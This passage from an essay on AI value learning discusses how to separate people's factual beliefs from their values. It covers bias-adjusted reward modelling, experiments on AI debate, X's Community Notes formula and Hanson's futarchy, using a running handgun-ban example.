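θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10. A choice that looks sound (D = 0.2) gets a β of 0.95, while one that looks biased (D = 0.8) gets 0.05. If three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses a sound answer, the three biased choices together start with a weight of less than 0.2, against 0.95 for the sound one. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the sound answer. If β is the same for everyone, the biased majority wins whatever its value.

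The researchers tested this on about 30,000 questions designed to trigger common reasoning errors, such as sticking too closely to a first impression. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the adjusted weights gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. Even when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by five to one, the model trained with adjusted weights gave the sound answer 53.5% of the time.

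The method depends on how well the judging model recognises each bias. For the 21 biases the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, the trained model scored more than 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and correct the judge's systematic errors.

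Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that bias can hide, and that a judge can detect the bias from the answer someone chose. This is reasonable for errors of logic. But Ben and Cal choose the same answer about the handgun ban, so the judge would also need information about what each of them believes and whether bans work. There is no agreed answer on whether bans work that could be used to correct the judge. If the judge were politically biased, it could misclassify the other side's choices as errors, and the reward model would then learn the judge's politics. Interventions that reveal bias, such as showing people real counter-evidence, could test whether some of the suspected biases are real.

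Giving a biased choice less weight also loses information about the rater's values. Ben's vote against the ban is partly evidence that he wants less crime, and a system that had a record of his belief could use that evidence.

### Two AI systems before a judge

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers developed it to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It could also help correct raters' factual beliefs before they make a choice that depends on those beliefs.

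Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy that argued for an answer chosen at random. The share of correct judgements was:

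| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its final advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be chance. But the advantage was larger among mainstream judges mainly because the single adviser misled them. When it argued for the wrong answer to those who had started with the right one, only about half kept their answer.

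This is a weaker test of political bias than the topic suggests. The sceptics were almost as accurate as the others at the start, so the claims can't have divided the two groups much. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, which both groups could accept.

A larger experiment used topics on which few people have taken sides, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in several versions of the task. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be luck. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8%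 to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss a debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

With two older AI models as judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall could be due to chance.

Debate should work well if people disagree mainly because they have seen different information. It could also work on Kunda's account, since it is harder to build a case for what you want to believe while an opponent points out its flaws. Debate looks less promising on Kahan's account, because every debate also gives the judge a fluent argument for her own side. A debate about whether handgun bans reduce crime would better test whether that matters.

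### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It began on Twitter, as X was then called, under the name Birdwatch. Its first version published a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, which allowed a large group to publish notes that only its own side liked. In 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a formula that Wojcik and colleagues describe:

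predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The system infers viewpoints from past ratings and publishes notes whose own score is at least 0.40.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, 90 of them with viewpoint +1 and 10 with viewpoint −1. The average rating is 0.3, and everyone is equally lenient.

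| | Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Share of all raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 0 | 90% | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.6 |

The old rule would have published both notes, but the formula publishes only note B because it attributes much of note A's support to a shared viewpoint. The real system also penalises high scores, especially a note's own score, so that it attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that one more favourable rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can even lower the note's own score.

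This approach fits Kahan's account well, because if group loyalty distorts judgements in opposite directions, it can't easily explain why both groups approve of the same note. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Republicans found notes chosen this way about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post.

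In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Raters' inferred viewpoints became less sharply divided, even among people who took part in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

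Raters can become less divided without becoming less biased. In September 2022 the platform began basing people's right to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that raters with minority viewpoints then moved towards the majority, and that controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. These raters may have learned to predict the consensus instead of giving their own opinion. Bertani's data end just as this rule began, but the system was already ignoring raters who disagreed with the outcome too often, so conformity could also explain some of the change in those data.

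The system also fails to publish many accurate notes when the two sides disagree about the facts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a report that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) also argues that requiring agreement can suppress fact-checks on political claims even when the evidence is clear. The formula also can't detect a mistake that both sides share.

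A value learner that copied the formula would also have trouble separating facts from values. Ben's doubt about the ban is a factual mistake and Cal's love of carrying a gun is a value, but the formula could attribute both to viewpoint. That is acceptable for choosing fact-checks, but a system meant to learn what people want would miss some of their real disagreements.

### Voting on goals and betting on facts

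In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes separating facts from values in government. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health and leisure. People would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. If the betting prices clearly implied that a policy would raise welfare, it would become law.

Traders would bet on the future welfare score if a handgun ban passes and, separately, if it doesn't. The market would cancel the bets for whichever option the country rejected. If traders expected a score of 62 with the ban and 58 without it, the ban would pass.

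The proposal assumes that people will set their wishes aside when enough money is at stake, or lose it to those who do. Paying people for accurate answers narrows partisan gaps in surveys, but most of the gap remains. Hanson has better evidence from markets, where traders can bet much more and ill-informed people can stay out. Racetrack odds improve on experts' predictions, and betting markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company did. But sales are easier to predict than a law's effects, and Hanson describes futarchy as an untried form of government.

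Traders can sometimes profit from a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof of this by Othman and Sandholm for certain markets. Suppose market prices forecast a score of 60 without the ban, which is correct, and 40 with it, but one trader knows that the true figure with the ban is 55. If she buys until the price reaches 55, the ban still fails and the market cancels her bets. If she keeps buying until the price passes 60, the ban becomes law. She has paid about 50 on average for bets worth 55, and the country ends up with a score of 55 instead of 60. Other traders could stop her by selling, but only if they know that the price is too high.

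Futarchy also needs values and beliefs to be separable. In an interview on Clearer Thinking, Hanson describes democracy as a way of combining values and information, and wants to change only how it combines information. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that the two can't be separated so easily. The weaker grades of fusion between values and beliefs don't defeat Hanson's plan, since a voter whose values distort her beliefs can still say that she wants less crime. But her wishes about a policy could still influence her vote on how to measure success. Someone who wants a ban on carrying guns, whatever its effects, could support a measure that counts shootings and ignores the freedom to carry a gun.

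*Response to Suri Re Futarchy* answers the objections that no single measure can capture people's values and that politicians would game any measure. Hanson replies that consistent decisions require a single scale anyway, and that politicians already pursue votes, which are an imperfect indicator. The first reply shows why a government might want such a scale, but it doesn't show that voters could agree on one.

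A value learner could divide the work in the same way on a smaller scale. It could ask Nina only how much a fall in crime is worth to her, and get the probability that the ban works from a prediction market or a panel of forecasters.

### Whether to correct people's beliefs

If separate questions show that Ben doubts the ban, developers still have to decide whether to act on his belief or on a better estimate. Horter and colleagues admit that letting a language model decide what is true, against people's explicit feedback, risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence when logic settles the answer, but on gun control, people on both sides made errors in the experiments, so the results don't show whether a ban would work.

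But leaving beliefs alone isn't neutral either, because a model trained on Ben's choices may pass his mistake on to users who never shared it.

A common answer is that a system should aim at what people would want if they were better informed. This has the advantage of judging Ben's choice by his own goal of less crime, but nobody can observe what a better-informed Ben would want. Information can also change what people care about. A month of reading about the victims of shootings may lead someone to value safety more, while a month of reading about people who defended themselves with a gun may lead the same person to value the freedom to carry one. Even if everything they read is true, it isn't obvious which of the resulting values should represent the person as they were before reading.

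The main objection is that people may want others to respect the beliefs tied to their identity. Ben might resent a system that kept correcting a view he shares with his oldest friends, just as Adam might resent one that kept casting doubt on John.

This objection is stronger for private matters than for public policy, because a gun law affects many people who don't share Ben's attachment to his belief. A system can also base its advice on a better estimate without trying to change his belief, as long as it tells him so that he can challenge the estimate.

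Ghafouri and colleagues think raters often make up answers on the spot. Developers would be wrong to treat such an answer as a conviction or to look for a true preference behind it, because there is nothing to respect or correct.

Developers could ask raters in advance whose estimate a system should use when careful research contradicts their own expectations. Many might choose the research but could still disagree about which research is careful. Debate, agreement across groups and betting markets are ways to avoid giving one party the final say on this, but they don't remove the problem. Rahman and colleagues, for example, counted a sceptic as wrong whenever she disagreed with labels based on expert fact-checks.

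A system that gives advice can often explain how the decision depends on the disputed fact instead of choosing an estimate. If the ban costs 0.7, it is worth supporting on Nina's values if its chance of working is above 14%, and on Omar's if the chance is above 7%. Each of them can then decide whom to believe about the chance. But a city that has to pass or reject the ban still needs an estimate.
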